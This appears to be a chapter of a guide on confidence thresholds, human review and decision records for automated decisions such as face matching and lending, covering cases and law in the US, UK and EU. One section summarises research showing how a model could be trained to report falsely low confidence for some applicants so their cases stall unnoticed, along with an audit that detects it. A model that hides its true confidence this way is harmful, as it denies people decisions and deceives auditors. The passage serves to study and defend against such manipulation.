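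A threshold that meets its target on the cases used to choose it may miss that target on new ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each answer came with a stated confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose the threshold that met a target for overall reliability with the least human review. They then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half, and counted it as a success only if it met the target with 95% statistical confidence. Across a range of targets, 46% of the thresholds passed when the researchers aimed exactly at the target, and 95% passed when they aimed five percentage points higher. A deployer should leave a margin too, and collect new test cases if it changes the threshold after seeing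 the results.

### Amazon Rekognition and the 80% default

The best-known dispute about a threshold concerns Amazon Rekognition. This software can compare a photo of a face with a stored collection of faces and return those whose similarity score, from 0 to 100, reaches a threshold. In 2018 the default threshold was 80.

That July, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, searched 25,000 public arrest photos for every member of the US Congress, using the software's default settings. Snow (2018) reports in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software matched 28 of the 535 members with somebody else's arrest photo. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. The test cost $12.33. BuzzFeed News reported that Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at Berkeley, independently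 verified the results.

Amazon blamed the 80% confidence threshold. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs or chairs but not for identifying people, and that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. A day later, Amazon was recommending 99%. In a blog post quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), the company wrote that it "continue[d] to recommend" that threshold for law enforcement. *About-Face*, a timeline by the American watchdog group POGO, notes that an earlier Amazon post, written with a police client, had used 85% in an example about finding persons of interest. Snow replied that Amazon did not ask customers what they were using the tool for and gave them all the same default.

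Amazon also reran the test with a threshold of 99% and a collection of 850,000 faces, and reported no misidentifications, according to GeekWire. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes Amazon's Matt Wood as stressing that this collection was about 30 times the size of the ACLU's. The rerun is good evidence that a stricter threshold removes false matches. But a stricter threshold can also reject correct matches, and the count of misidentifications does not measure how many were rejected. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, repeated the ACLU's test two years later and found that at 80% the software wrongly matched an average of 32 of 530 members, but it could not measure missed matches either.

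The argument about the right setting had little bearing on what Amazon's known police customer did. In early 2019 Gizmodo asked the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, whether it followed the 99% advice. A spokesperson answered, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The system returned the five most similar faces, however low their scores.

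The office had a reasonable defence. It treated the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct match that scored 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. Amazon told Gizmodo that ignoring the 99% advice was not irresponsible use, and Wood defended the office by saying that people reviewed every lead. Amazon recommended 99% again in policy guidelines it published soon afterwards.

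A fixed list of five always contains five people, even when the person in the photo is not in the collection. POGO compares this with eyewitness line-ups, where good practice is to tell witnesses that the suspect may not be present, so that they do not feel obliged to pick the closest likeness. Software that shows five faces with no cutoff gives the investigator no such warning. With a cutoff, a search can return nobody, which is often the correct result.

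### Why a similarity score is not a probability

A similarity score of 99 is a value on a scale specific to Amazon's model, not a 99% chance that two photos show the same person. The chance that a match is correct also depends on how many faces the software compared and on whether the person was in the collection, because if they weren't, every match is false, even one that scores 99.9.

Suppose that at some threshold the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people. Each comparison then has a 0.99999 chance of avoiding a false match. A search of 25,000 photos makes 25,000 comparisons. If these are independent, the chance that all of them avoid a false match is 0.99999^25,000, or about 0.78, so about 22% of searches will produce at least one. A search of 850,000 photos at the same error rate would produce an average of 8.5 false matches.

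In the ACLU's test, searching 25,000 arrest photos for 535 members of Congress took about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 misidentified members had one false match, the software was wrong only about once in every 480,000 comparisons, but it still matched one member in 19 with a stranger's arrest photo.

AWS publishes a more recent figure in its service card for face matching. The testing laboratory iBeta used sharp, well-lit photos, a threshold of 95 and six groups defined by skin tone and sex. In the worst-performing group, the software correctly told different people apart 99.99988% of the time, wrongly matching 1.2 pairs in a million. A landlord who compares a tenant's face with one passport photo can almost ignore that risk, but at the same rate a search of ten million faces would return about 12 wrong people. AWS warns in the card that larger collections need more care.

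A deployer can give confidence scores of this kind a meaning by testing. It collects pairs of photos like those it will use, records which pairs show the same person, and counts the false matches and missed matches at several thresholds. Kroll therefore went too far when he told BuzzFeed News that such scores are inherently meaningless because they are specific to each model. But the deployer cannot put a similarity of 99 into the deferral rule as if *p* were 0.99.

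### What Amazon advises and permits now

Amazon still recommends a similarity threshold of 99% where accurate matches are important. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* (online in January 2026) warns that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match, and says that police should use the results only to narrow the set of possible matches for human analysis. The service card gives example thresholds of 95 for checking identity documents and 80 for sorting family photos. It leaves the choice to customers, who should test different thresholds on representative photos.

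A police department cannot make a face search in a criminal investigation acceptable to Amazon just by setting the threshold at 99%. Amazon suspended police use of the face-matching feature in June 2020, at first for a year and then indefinitely. The service card, current as of October 2024, says that the moratorium covers criminal investigations and refers customers to the service terms for details.

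For other customers, AWS recommends in its developer documentation that a person check the result before any decision that affects someone's rights, privacy or access to services. But its marketing piece *The Facts on Facial Recognition* praises Aella Credit, a West African lender, for using Rekognition to verify customers' identity "without any human intervention". Someone the check wrongly rejects may not get a bank loan, which surely affects their access to services. AWS also suggests accepting a face only if a separate identifier, such as an account number, points to the same person, a safeguard that needs no reviewer.

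### Services that send cases to reviewers

Comparing a score with a threshold takes one line of code. It is harder to build a review queue, give reviewers the right information and record their decisions, and for several years cloud providers sold services to handle this work.

AWS explains that customers using Amazon Augmented AI with Rekognition could choose between two ways of sending results to people. They could set a confidence threshold, so that reviewers received only the results that scored below it, or a sampling percentage, so that reviewers received a random share of all results. The service also supplied the web page where reviewers read their instructions and entered their answers.

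A deployer should use both a threshold and random sampling, because they serve different purposes. With a threshold, reviewers see only the doubtful cases, so errors the classifier makes with a confidence of 0.99 can go unnoticed. Randomly sampling the automatic decisions finds such errors, but few of them in time to help the person concerned. If the lender in the earlier example checked 300 of its 7,800 automatic decisions a month and found nine errors, it could conclude that its true selective risk was probably between 1.4% and 5.6%. These checks would take another 75 hours of staff time.

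AWS closed Augmented AI, its human review service, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Google had already dropped Human-in-the-Loop, the equivalent feature in Document AI, and set January 2025 as the end date. Both companies still advise human review for important decisions, but new customers now have to build a review queue or buy one elsewhere, which makes it more tempting to skip the review.

### Scores that put cases in the wrong order

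Routing by threshold works only if the cases below the threshold contain more than their share of the mistakes. According to Doku, raising the threshold improves or maintains the accuracy of the automatic decisions exactly when the cases that drop out are no more accurate than those that remain. If answers scored between 0.90 and 0.95 are right 97% of the time and those above 0.95 only 94%, a lender that raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 will send its more accurate answers to reviewers and lower the accuracy of its automatic decisions.

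This can easily happen when the world changes. Doku tested predictions of film ratings, using the number of past ratings as a measure of confidence. This measure worked well when the main problem was a lack of data about new users or films. When the task was to predict later ratings from earlier ones, it broke the condition as often as choosing cases at random, because old ratings were plentiful but out of date. Measuring the disagreement between several models, or accounting for how recent the data was, reduced the violations from three to one or two. Film ratings are very different from loans, but a long repayment history that ends just before a recession could mislead a lender in the same way.

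Rabanser and Papernot found a similar effect in images. The more they distorted a set of test photos, the further the classifier fell short of a perfect ranking, and it also did worse on cancer images from a hospital system not included in its training data. They also warn against histogram binning, which corrects scores by giving every case within a range the same value. If 500 applications all end up with a score of 0.91, the lender can only defer all of them or none, and loses any information in the original scores about which were riskier.

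The confidence that language models state in words has both problems. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems and measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. The systems ranged from 56% to 71%, and the more accurate ones did not do noticeably better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach an overall reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and none of them gave a workable threshold, so people had to review every case. A deployer who chose among these systems by accuracy alone could end up paying for far more staff.

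### Groups that wait longer

Coverage can differ widely between groups even when it is 78% overall. Suppose 8,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are salaried and 2,000 are self-employed, and the software defers 15% of the first group and 50% of the second. The self-employed then make up 20% of applicants but about 45% (1,000 of 2,200) of the people who have to wait for a loan officer.

The applicants who do not wait may be worse off. If the software makes 136 mistakes among the 6,800 salaried applicants it decides alone, and 98 among the 1,000 self-employed, its selective risk is still 3% overall. For the self-employed it is 9.8%, more than twice the officers' error rate, because the software is more often confident and wrong about them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed in their 2020 paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, that this pattern is common.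 On five image and text datasets, letting a model decline its least confident cases raised average accuracy but often widened gaps between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for one of them.

Deferring more cases is therefore no remedy by itself. A lender should calculate coverage, selective risk and waiting time for each group it is concerned about. If the results are poor for one group, better data about its members will usually help more than a higher threshold for everyone.

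### Deferral as a way of turning people down

If someone needs a loan by Friday, leaving their application in a queue until Monday amounts to a refusal. *Confidential Guardian* (2025), by Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, shows how a dishonest lender could exploit this by training a model to report low confidence for certain applicants, such as those from one neighbourhood, even though the model could predict their repayments well. The lender could then leave those applications undecided and blame the model's uncertainty. An ordinary test would not reveal the manipulation, because the model's accuracy would barely change.

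Their defence relies on calibration. A model trained to report falsely low confidence will be right much more often than its scores suggest, so an auditor can look for groups whose scores are far too low. The lender also supplies a cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one it uses, without revealing the model. The audit works only if the test cases include people from the affected group. The paper shows that the abuse is possible but offers no evidence that any lender has done it. An understaffed review queue can have the same effect without bad intent, and a deployer can detect this by recording how many deferred cases remain undecided after a week.

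### Deferred cases that nobody checks

Much of the research on deferral assumes the quality of human decisions instead of measuring it. Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are always right, as do Singh and colleagues in their main results. Singh and colleagues report that one of their methods reduced the average cost per case to 0.021, on a scale where a false positive costs 1, by deferring 71.9% of cases. That average apparently excludes the cost of the reviews. A more useful result for a deployer comes from a separate comparison that assigned each review a cost of 0.5, in which a version of the method still cost 38.6% less than a well-chosen threshold without deferral.

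Chatrath and colleagues assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, and acknowledge that no threshold could therefore bring any of their systems above 90% accuracy overall. Reaching even 85% required people to review more than nine cases in ten. They also calculate how accurate reviewers would have to be for each threshold to meet its target. At the 76% target, reviewers needed to be right about 68% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so Luna would have missed the target if reviewers were only slightly less accurate than assumed.

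A deployer can make the same calculation and then check whether its reviewers are as accurate as the calculation assumes. It can give a random sample of deferred files to a second officer who does not see the first decision or the model's label, and later compare both decisions with what happened. Without such a check, the 4% reviewer error rate in the deferral rule is a guess. If the true rate is 12%, the lender whose errors cost £500 each should have set its threshold at 0.84, and its reviews of applications scored between 0.84 and 0.92 have cost more than they saved.

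## Keeping decision rules and records outside the model

The usual advice is for a lender to store its chosen threshold with its other rules in the policy layer, where staff can read, approve and change the rules without modifying the model.

Suppose a lender must not lend to minors. One line of ordinary code that checks the date of birth will reject every minor, provided the date is right. A model trained on past applications in which minors were always refused would probably learn to score them badly, but it might still give a 17-year-old with a steady income 0.95 for "will repay". A compliance officer who could never inspect a neural network can read and approve the line of code. If the legal age changes, a developer edits one number, whereas retraining the model would alter every applicant's score and force the lender to repeat its calibration tests.

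The lender can also test a new rule on old cases. Before raising its threshold from 0.92 to 0.95, it can apply the new threshold to last month's stored scores and count how many more applications would go to loan officers.

The robodebt affair showed that when rules are easy to change, it is also easy to make bad changes. Every version of a policy therefore needs a number, a start date and the name of the person who approved it.

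### A policy for the loan example

A British lender with a threshold of 0.92 could start with five rules. The software checks them in order and stops at the first one that applies.

1. Age: if the applicant is under 18, refuse.
2. Payslip: if there is no payslip, return the application and ask for one.
3. No automatic refusals: if the model predicts default, send the case to a loan officer, whatever the score.
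4. Approval: if the model predicts repayment with a score of at least 0.92, approve.
5. Everything else: send the case to a loan officer.

The last rule covers situations that nobody foresaw. If the scoring service fails and returns no score, the application goes to an officer. If the lender had written "approve everything else" instead, the system could have approved loans without a score during an outage.

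The last rule would send predicted defaults to an officer anyway, but the rule against automatic refusals protects against later edits. If somebody adds "refuse if default scores 0.99 or more" further down the list, the software will stop before reaching the new rule.

Moving a single rule can change who gets a loan:

| Applicant | Rules as written | Payslip rule moved to the top | Approval rule moved to the top |
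|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 17, has a payslip, "will repay" 0.95 | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Aged 17, no payslip, "will repay" 0.95 | Refused | Asked for a payslip | Approved |
| Adult, no payslip, "will repay" 0.95 | Asked for a payslip | Asked for a payslip | Approved |
| Adult, has a payslip, "will default" 0.62 | Loan officer | Loan officer | Loan officer |

If the approval rule comes first, the lender makes loans it is not allowed to make. Putting the payslip rule first does less harm, but the lender then asks a 17-year-old for a payslip and refuses her as soon as she sends it.

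The policy also contains a conflict. The age rule refuses minors automatically, while the third rule is supposed to prevent automatic refusals. Because the software stops at the first match, it applies the age rule and no officer sees the case. If the software collected every matching rule, it would have two incompatible instructions, "refuse" and "send to an officer", and would need another rule to choose between them. The lender's managers have to decide which outcome they intended. Sending minors' applications to an officer would add little work, since few minors apply, and would catch adults who mistyped their year of birth.

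*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance, distinguishes a system's own decision from a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. A lender's age limit looks similar, so an automatic refusal under that limit may not count as automated decision-making. An approval rule is different, even if a human wrote it, because its result depends on a model's evaluation of the applicant. The lender can't argue that a person was involved because a person wrote the policy. The ICO does not count designing a system as meaningful human involvement, since it happens long before anyone's case arrives.

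A tester can check every case in a policy this small. It depends on four facts: age, payslip, label and score. If each can fall on either side of its rule or be missing, there are 81 combinations, which take an afternoon to test. A model that reads a year of bank transactions has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all.

### Models that can answer "undecided"

In the policy above, the model always picks repayment or default, and the lender's rules determine which answers are treated as doubtful. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model from the company Simple Machine Mind that returns probabilities for three answers: "yes", "no" and "TBD" (to be decided). Its training data included examples that people or software had labelled TBD because the evidence was incomplete or contradictory. The model can therefore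 learn to recognise unclear cases that a low score on a forced choice may not reveal.

The deployer's thresholds and routing rules stay outside this model. The deployer can therefore send more cases to review in a high-risk workflow and fewer in a low-risk one without retraining the model, as long as it records each change. The model classified 82.6% of 44,597 test cases correctly. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was lowest for TBD at 0.80, compared with 0.83 for "yes" and 0.85 for "no".

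The separation is incomplete because whoever labelled the training examples decided what counts as too little evidence. A lender cannot read or edit that judgement the way it can edit a threshold. It can only add stricter rules, or override a TBD answer without knowing why the model gave it.

The routing rule shows why it helps to have rules in the open. Each answer has its own threshold. As Chandrasekaran writes the formula, the software returns the most likely answer if any answer clears its threshold, and TBD otherwise. Suppose a lender sets thresholds of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", and a case gets 0.60 for "yes", 0.35 for "no" and 0.05 for TBD. Because "no" clears its threshold, the software returns the most likely answer, "yes", even though 0.60 is far below the 0.9 that "yes" requires. The problem disappears if all three thresholds are equal. It may be only a slip in notation, but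 a reader can find it in a few minutes and a developer can fix it in one line.

### Enough evidence to decide

A score can be high even when the file contains too little information. An applicant with two months of transactions might get 0.96 for repayment because those two months resemble a good customer's. The lender could add a rule that sends anyone with less than six months of history to an officer, whatever the score.

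In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested a fuller version of this idea on job interviews. For each answer, a language model classified the evidence on three criteria as positive, negative or insufficient. It also had to quote the candidate, and ordinary software checked that the quoted words appeared in the answer. Fixed rules then produced the recommendation. Verified negative evidence on any criterion meant "do not advance", verified positive evidence on all three meant "advance", and everything else meant "defer".

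This separates missing evidence from negative evidence, which an average score can mix up. A candidate who never mentions testing her code and one who describes skipping the tests might both get 1 out of 4.

The strictest version added a consistency check. Each answer existed in three wordings with roughly the same content, and if the wordings led to different recommendations, the system deferred all three. The final test used 216 answers:

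| Method | Answers decided | Coverage | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from 1 to 4 | 154 | 71.3% | 3 (1.95%) |
| Evidence classes | 200 | 92.6% | 9 (4.5%) |
| Evidence classes, checked quotations and consistency check | 184 | 85.2% | 7 (3.8%) |

The plain score had the lowest rate of disagreement but left the most answers undecided. The consistency check deferred 11 further answers, of which ten had agreed with the reference and one had not. Agreement with the reference is only a rough guide to whether a decision was good, because a language model wrote the interview answers and the reference judgements were made with AI help. Alsayed accepts that the results do not show who would do the job well.

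The experiment is therefore poor evidence that sufficiency rules make decisions more accurate. They are better justified because they stop an employer from treating silence as a fault and record a reason that somebody can check. The quotation check proves only that the candidate said the words, not that the words support the conclusion.

### What the products can guarantee

Vendors sell several kinds of software that applies rules around a model, often under the same labels, "policy" and "guardrails". Some products use ordinary code to apply the rules and others use another model, and this difference determines what a deployer can rely on.

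Rule engines work like the loan policy. Amazon Fraud Detector gave each event a score from 0 to 1,000 and let customers write rules that turned scores and other facts into outcomes such as "block" or "review". Customers could choose whether the software stopped at the first matching rule or returned the outcomes of all matching rules. AWS closed the service to new customers in November 2025, but general-purpose engines can apply rules to any model's scores, and no vendor can withdraw an open-source engine such as Drools from a deployer that already runs it. DMN, a standard notation for decision tables, requires the author to state what happens when several rows match. One setting treats any overlap as an error, which would have exposed the lender's conflict over minors. A rule engine guarantees that the same facts, score and rules always produce the same action, but it does not check whether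 the payslip is forged or the score is wrong.

Cloud guardrails mostly check the text passing between users and a language model. At the end of 2025, AWS, Microsoft and Google all sold filters that screen for insults, violence, personal data or topics the customer has banned. Lists of forbidden words work exactly as written, but most of the other filters are classifiers, so they produce false positives and false negatives.

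A content filter can't replace rules for making decisions about people. A polite letter refusing a loan to a qualified applicant would pass any such filter because it contains nothing offensive. A filter can also harm applicants. If an applicant explains that she fell into debt after leaving a violent partner, a filter for violence might block her explanation, and the loan officer would never read it. A lender that says it has "guardrails" may be filtering out embarrassing text without checking its decisions about applicants.

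AWS's Automated Reasoning checks come closer to a decision rule. They turn a written policy into formal logic and test whether a model's answer is consistent with it. The logic is exact, but a language model translates the answer into logical form, and a translation error can produce a definite verdict on the wrong statement. The checks only report a finding, so the deployer's own software must determine what happens next.

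Authorisation policies control what an AI agent may do. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a program that issues loan offers. In December 2025, AWS previewed a product that enforces such policies, built on its open-source policy language Cedar. Each time the agent tries to use a tool through AWS's gateway, the software checks the request against written rules, for instance that offers may not exceed £10,000. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, so the order of the rules makes no difference. The limit applies regardless of the agent's instructions. But the policy does not determine whether an applicant deserves a £9,000 loan, and it does not cover tools that the agent can reach without the gateway.

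According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to limit an AI agent's autonomy with guardrails, permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent can do with personal data. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose. The ICO set out these views in a call for evidence that closed on 20 November, so they may change.

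The last kind of product is a language model that classifies cases against a policy written in plain language. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, mainly for moderating content. A developer supplies the policy and a text, and the model returns a classification with its reasoning. The developer can change the policy by editing a paragraph. The weights are free to download, so a deployer can keep the same version indefinitely. Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API also accept criteria in plain language.

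These models are the most convenient of the four and offer the weakest guarantee. Everyone can read the policy, but a model applies it, and may misapply a clause or treat two similar cases differently. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate. A model that reads a policy may be a sensible way to judge whether a letter counts as proof of employment, which is hard to express in code, but the lender should still check the applicant's age in code.

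### What to record

An auditor who asks why a lender approved or refused somebody needs to reconstruct the whole path from data to decision. For the applicant whose loan officer noticed a new permanent contract, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 20417, 3 March, 10:14 |
| Input | A copy of the data that the model received |
| Model | Version 3.2; for a language model, also the prompt and settings |
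| Scores | "Will default" 0.62, "will repay" 0.38 |
| Policy | Version 7, threshold 0.92 |
| Rule that applied | No automatic refusals: send to a loan officer |
| Reviewer | Officer 12, who saw the new contract and overruled the model |
| Outcome | Approved on 4 March, applicant told the same day |

The record should include a copy of the input. If it only points to the customer's file, and the file changes in April, nobody will be able to tell what input the model received in March. The policy version matters because the same score can lead to different outcomes before and after a rule change.

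Chandrasekaran proposes a similar record, with an identifier for the input, the model and policy versions, the probabilities, the threshold and the final label. This would show why the software sent a case to a human reviewer, but not what the reviewer did with it. The ICO advises organisations to document how a human took part in each decision. It also expects them to record every decision an AI system makes, and whether the person affected asked for human intervention, gave their views or contested the result.

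Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and significant changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. It has no such list for credit models, so a provider could log every score and still omit the rule that was applied, especially if the rule is in the deployer's own software. The deployer should therefore plan to keep its own log of the rules it applies to scores.

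Under the Act, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is short for a lender, which will need the original scores years later to test their calibration. American lenders generally have to keep consumer credit applications and related records for 25 months.

European standards bodies are drafting the detail in prEN 18229-1, which went out for comment in May 2026 with a warning on its cover that it is not yet a European Standard. The draft, aimed mainly at providers, calls for continual reassessment of which events to log. Its clauses on those events follow the purposes in Article 12, with a separate part for remote biometric identification. It relies on an international standard that is also unfinished, so a provider will probably need both.

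The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging for AI systems in general. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and a catalogue entry for the European version gives June 2027 as the publication date. The draft describes a log entry as combining parts such as a timestamp, the source of the entry, the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. One of its example events is a user overriding the system. Entries of this kind would show whether loan officers ever disagree with the model. The draft also allows logging to start only when a case crosses a threshold or triggers a policy rule.

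Under the draft, risk determines which events a system logs, and the provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. Two providers of similar credit models could therefore keep rather different logs and both comply. A deployer should read those criteria before buying, because it cannot recover events the system never recorded. The provider must also document what happens when the log runs out of memory, which can leave records missing.

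Complete logs create a privacy problem because they gather salaries, addresses and sometimes health information in one place. The draft requires organisations to identify their security and privacy needs and protect the information accordingly. A lender, for example, might let its developers see scores and rules but not names, and delete the input once the period for complaints and audits has passed.

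### Giving the person a reason

Good records make it possible to explain a decision to the person it affects. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also still a draft, the ICO asks for information about the actual outcome and says that repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it found. The ICO recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points, or of the factors considered at each.

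A policy layer supplies some of these reasons with little extra work. An applicant can understand and act on the message "We returned your application because it had no payslip." "The model predicted default" is much less useful because it doesn't give the reason for the prediction, which is still inside the model.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with that harder case in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it gave her even suggested that she was creditworthy. The court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

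An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each factor for the woman it scored, and other people's scores over a year. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to explain a decision, and that a complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining it. A lender therefore has to use its log of an applicant's case to work out a clear explanation for her, because sending the log alone would not satisfy the ruling.

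The judges suggested that one way to do this is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender with good records can take the stored input, change one fact and run the case again. It might find that with 14 months in her current job instead of five, the applicant would have scored 0.93 for repayment and received the loan. This works only if the lender still has access to the same model version and policy. The choice of fact also matters, because several changes might each have reversed the result and some, such as being ten years older, are no help to her. The Court said that a national court could find such an explanation sufficient, but did not say that it always is.

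Companies often refuse to explain scores on the grounds that their methods are trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

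In the United States, a lender must notify a credit applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's statement that it is insufficient to cite the lender's "internal standards or policies" or a failure to reach a qualifying score, so "You scored below 0.92" is not a lawful reason.

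The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the right reason depends on which part of the process the applicant failed, so a lender needs to know which rule applied:

| What happened | What the reason must be |
|---|---|
| The age rule refused a minor | That specific factor |
| The file lacked information the applicant could provide, and the lender could not decide without it | The application was incomplete |
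| The file lacked something, but the lender had enough data and refused on other grounds | Those other grounds, and not incompleteness |
| The scoring system alone led to the refusal | Factors that the system actually scored |
| The applicant passed the scoring stage, then an officer refused | Factors that the officer reviewed |
| The score was inconclusive, then an officer refused | Factors from both the score and the officer's review |

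For the scoring stage, the CFPB accepts several methods of choosing which reasons to give for a denial. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If she got 20 points for payment history against an average of 45, and 30 for length of residence against an average of 35, payment history is the main reason, because she fell 25 points short on it and only 5 on the other. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. A notice that is lawful in Ohio could therefore fail to satisfy a court in Vienna, which would want to know how the lender used her data.

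Deregulation has not removed these duties. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on adverse-action notices, including one about complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. But the circulars only interpreted the regulation, which remains in force along with its commentary. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notices.

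The points method suits a traditional scorecard, which adds up a number for each factor. A decision model that reads a whole application and returns "will default, 0.97" doesn't provide those numbers. The reasons in a notice must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and a plausible reason written by a language model may not do that. Changing one fact at a time and watching the score is slower than asking a language model, but it at least tests the model that made the prediction. If the lender still has no reason it can defend, it should not let that model's score decide who gets credit in the United States.

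## Designing human review that can change the outcome

A loan officer who opens a deferred application can correct the software only if she has time to read the file, knows something beyond the model's answer, and can approve the loan without getting into trouble. European and British texts now ask for roughly these conditions, though they differ on who must provide them. Experiments on people who review AI output suggest these conditions are hard to meet.

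### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and they must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

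- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A switch that sends every application to a loan officer could halt a credit model safely, whereas a halt that left applicants without an answer would be safe only for the lender.

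The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The provider must make reviewers aware of it, but many of its causes lie with the deployer. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot stop a bank from giving each officer 100 files a day. Article 26 does separately require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence.

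Enforcement will also be difficult. To show that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would have to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the European standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standard on oversight is still unfinished, so its drafters could add such references.

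### Involvement in every decision

The AI Act's rule concerns the design of a system, whereas the ICO's draft criteria apply to each decision about a person. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
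- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

An officer may be able to change an outcome without having the authority to do so. For example, her screen might have an "approve" button that she isn't allowed to press without a manager's consent.

Spot checks do not meet the test. If an officer reads one automatic refusal in ten, the other nine are still made without human involvement. Checking a random sample is a good way to find errors, but it does not change the legal position of applicants whose refusals were not reviewed.

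The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment. A tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and also shows the manager their answers. She has been trained to review everyone, but she reads the files of green candidates, looks at some of the amber candidates, and glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although she clicked the button each time. In a contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, and can also consult their CVs, before deciding. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement.

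Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes an earlier ICO suggestion to show reviewers a confidence score with each output. The ICO also wanted reviewers to have a healthy scepticism, know roughly how often the system was wrong, and feel able to override it without being penalised.

### A second look afterwards

The ICO sets similar standards for the reviewer in human intervention, which is the later review at a person's request, but gives that review a different legal role.

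| | Human involvement | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | After the decision |
| Who starts it | The organisation, in every case | The affected person |
| Legal role | Takes the decision outside the rules on ADM | Is one of the safeguards those rules require |
| What the reviewer considers | The relevant data and factors | The same, plus any new evidence from the person |
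| Deadline | Early enough to change the outcome | One month, plus up to two more if the request is complex or the person makes several |

The reviewer needs the original facts the system used, so a lender that did not keep the model's input cannot offer a proper review. The deadline is also too long for urgent decisions. An applicant who needed the money for a rental deposit gains little if she wins her case three weeks later.

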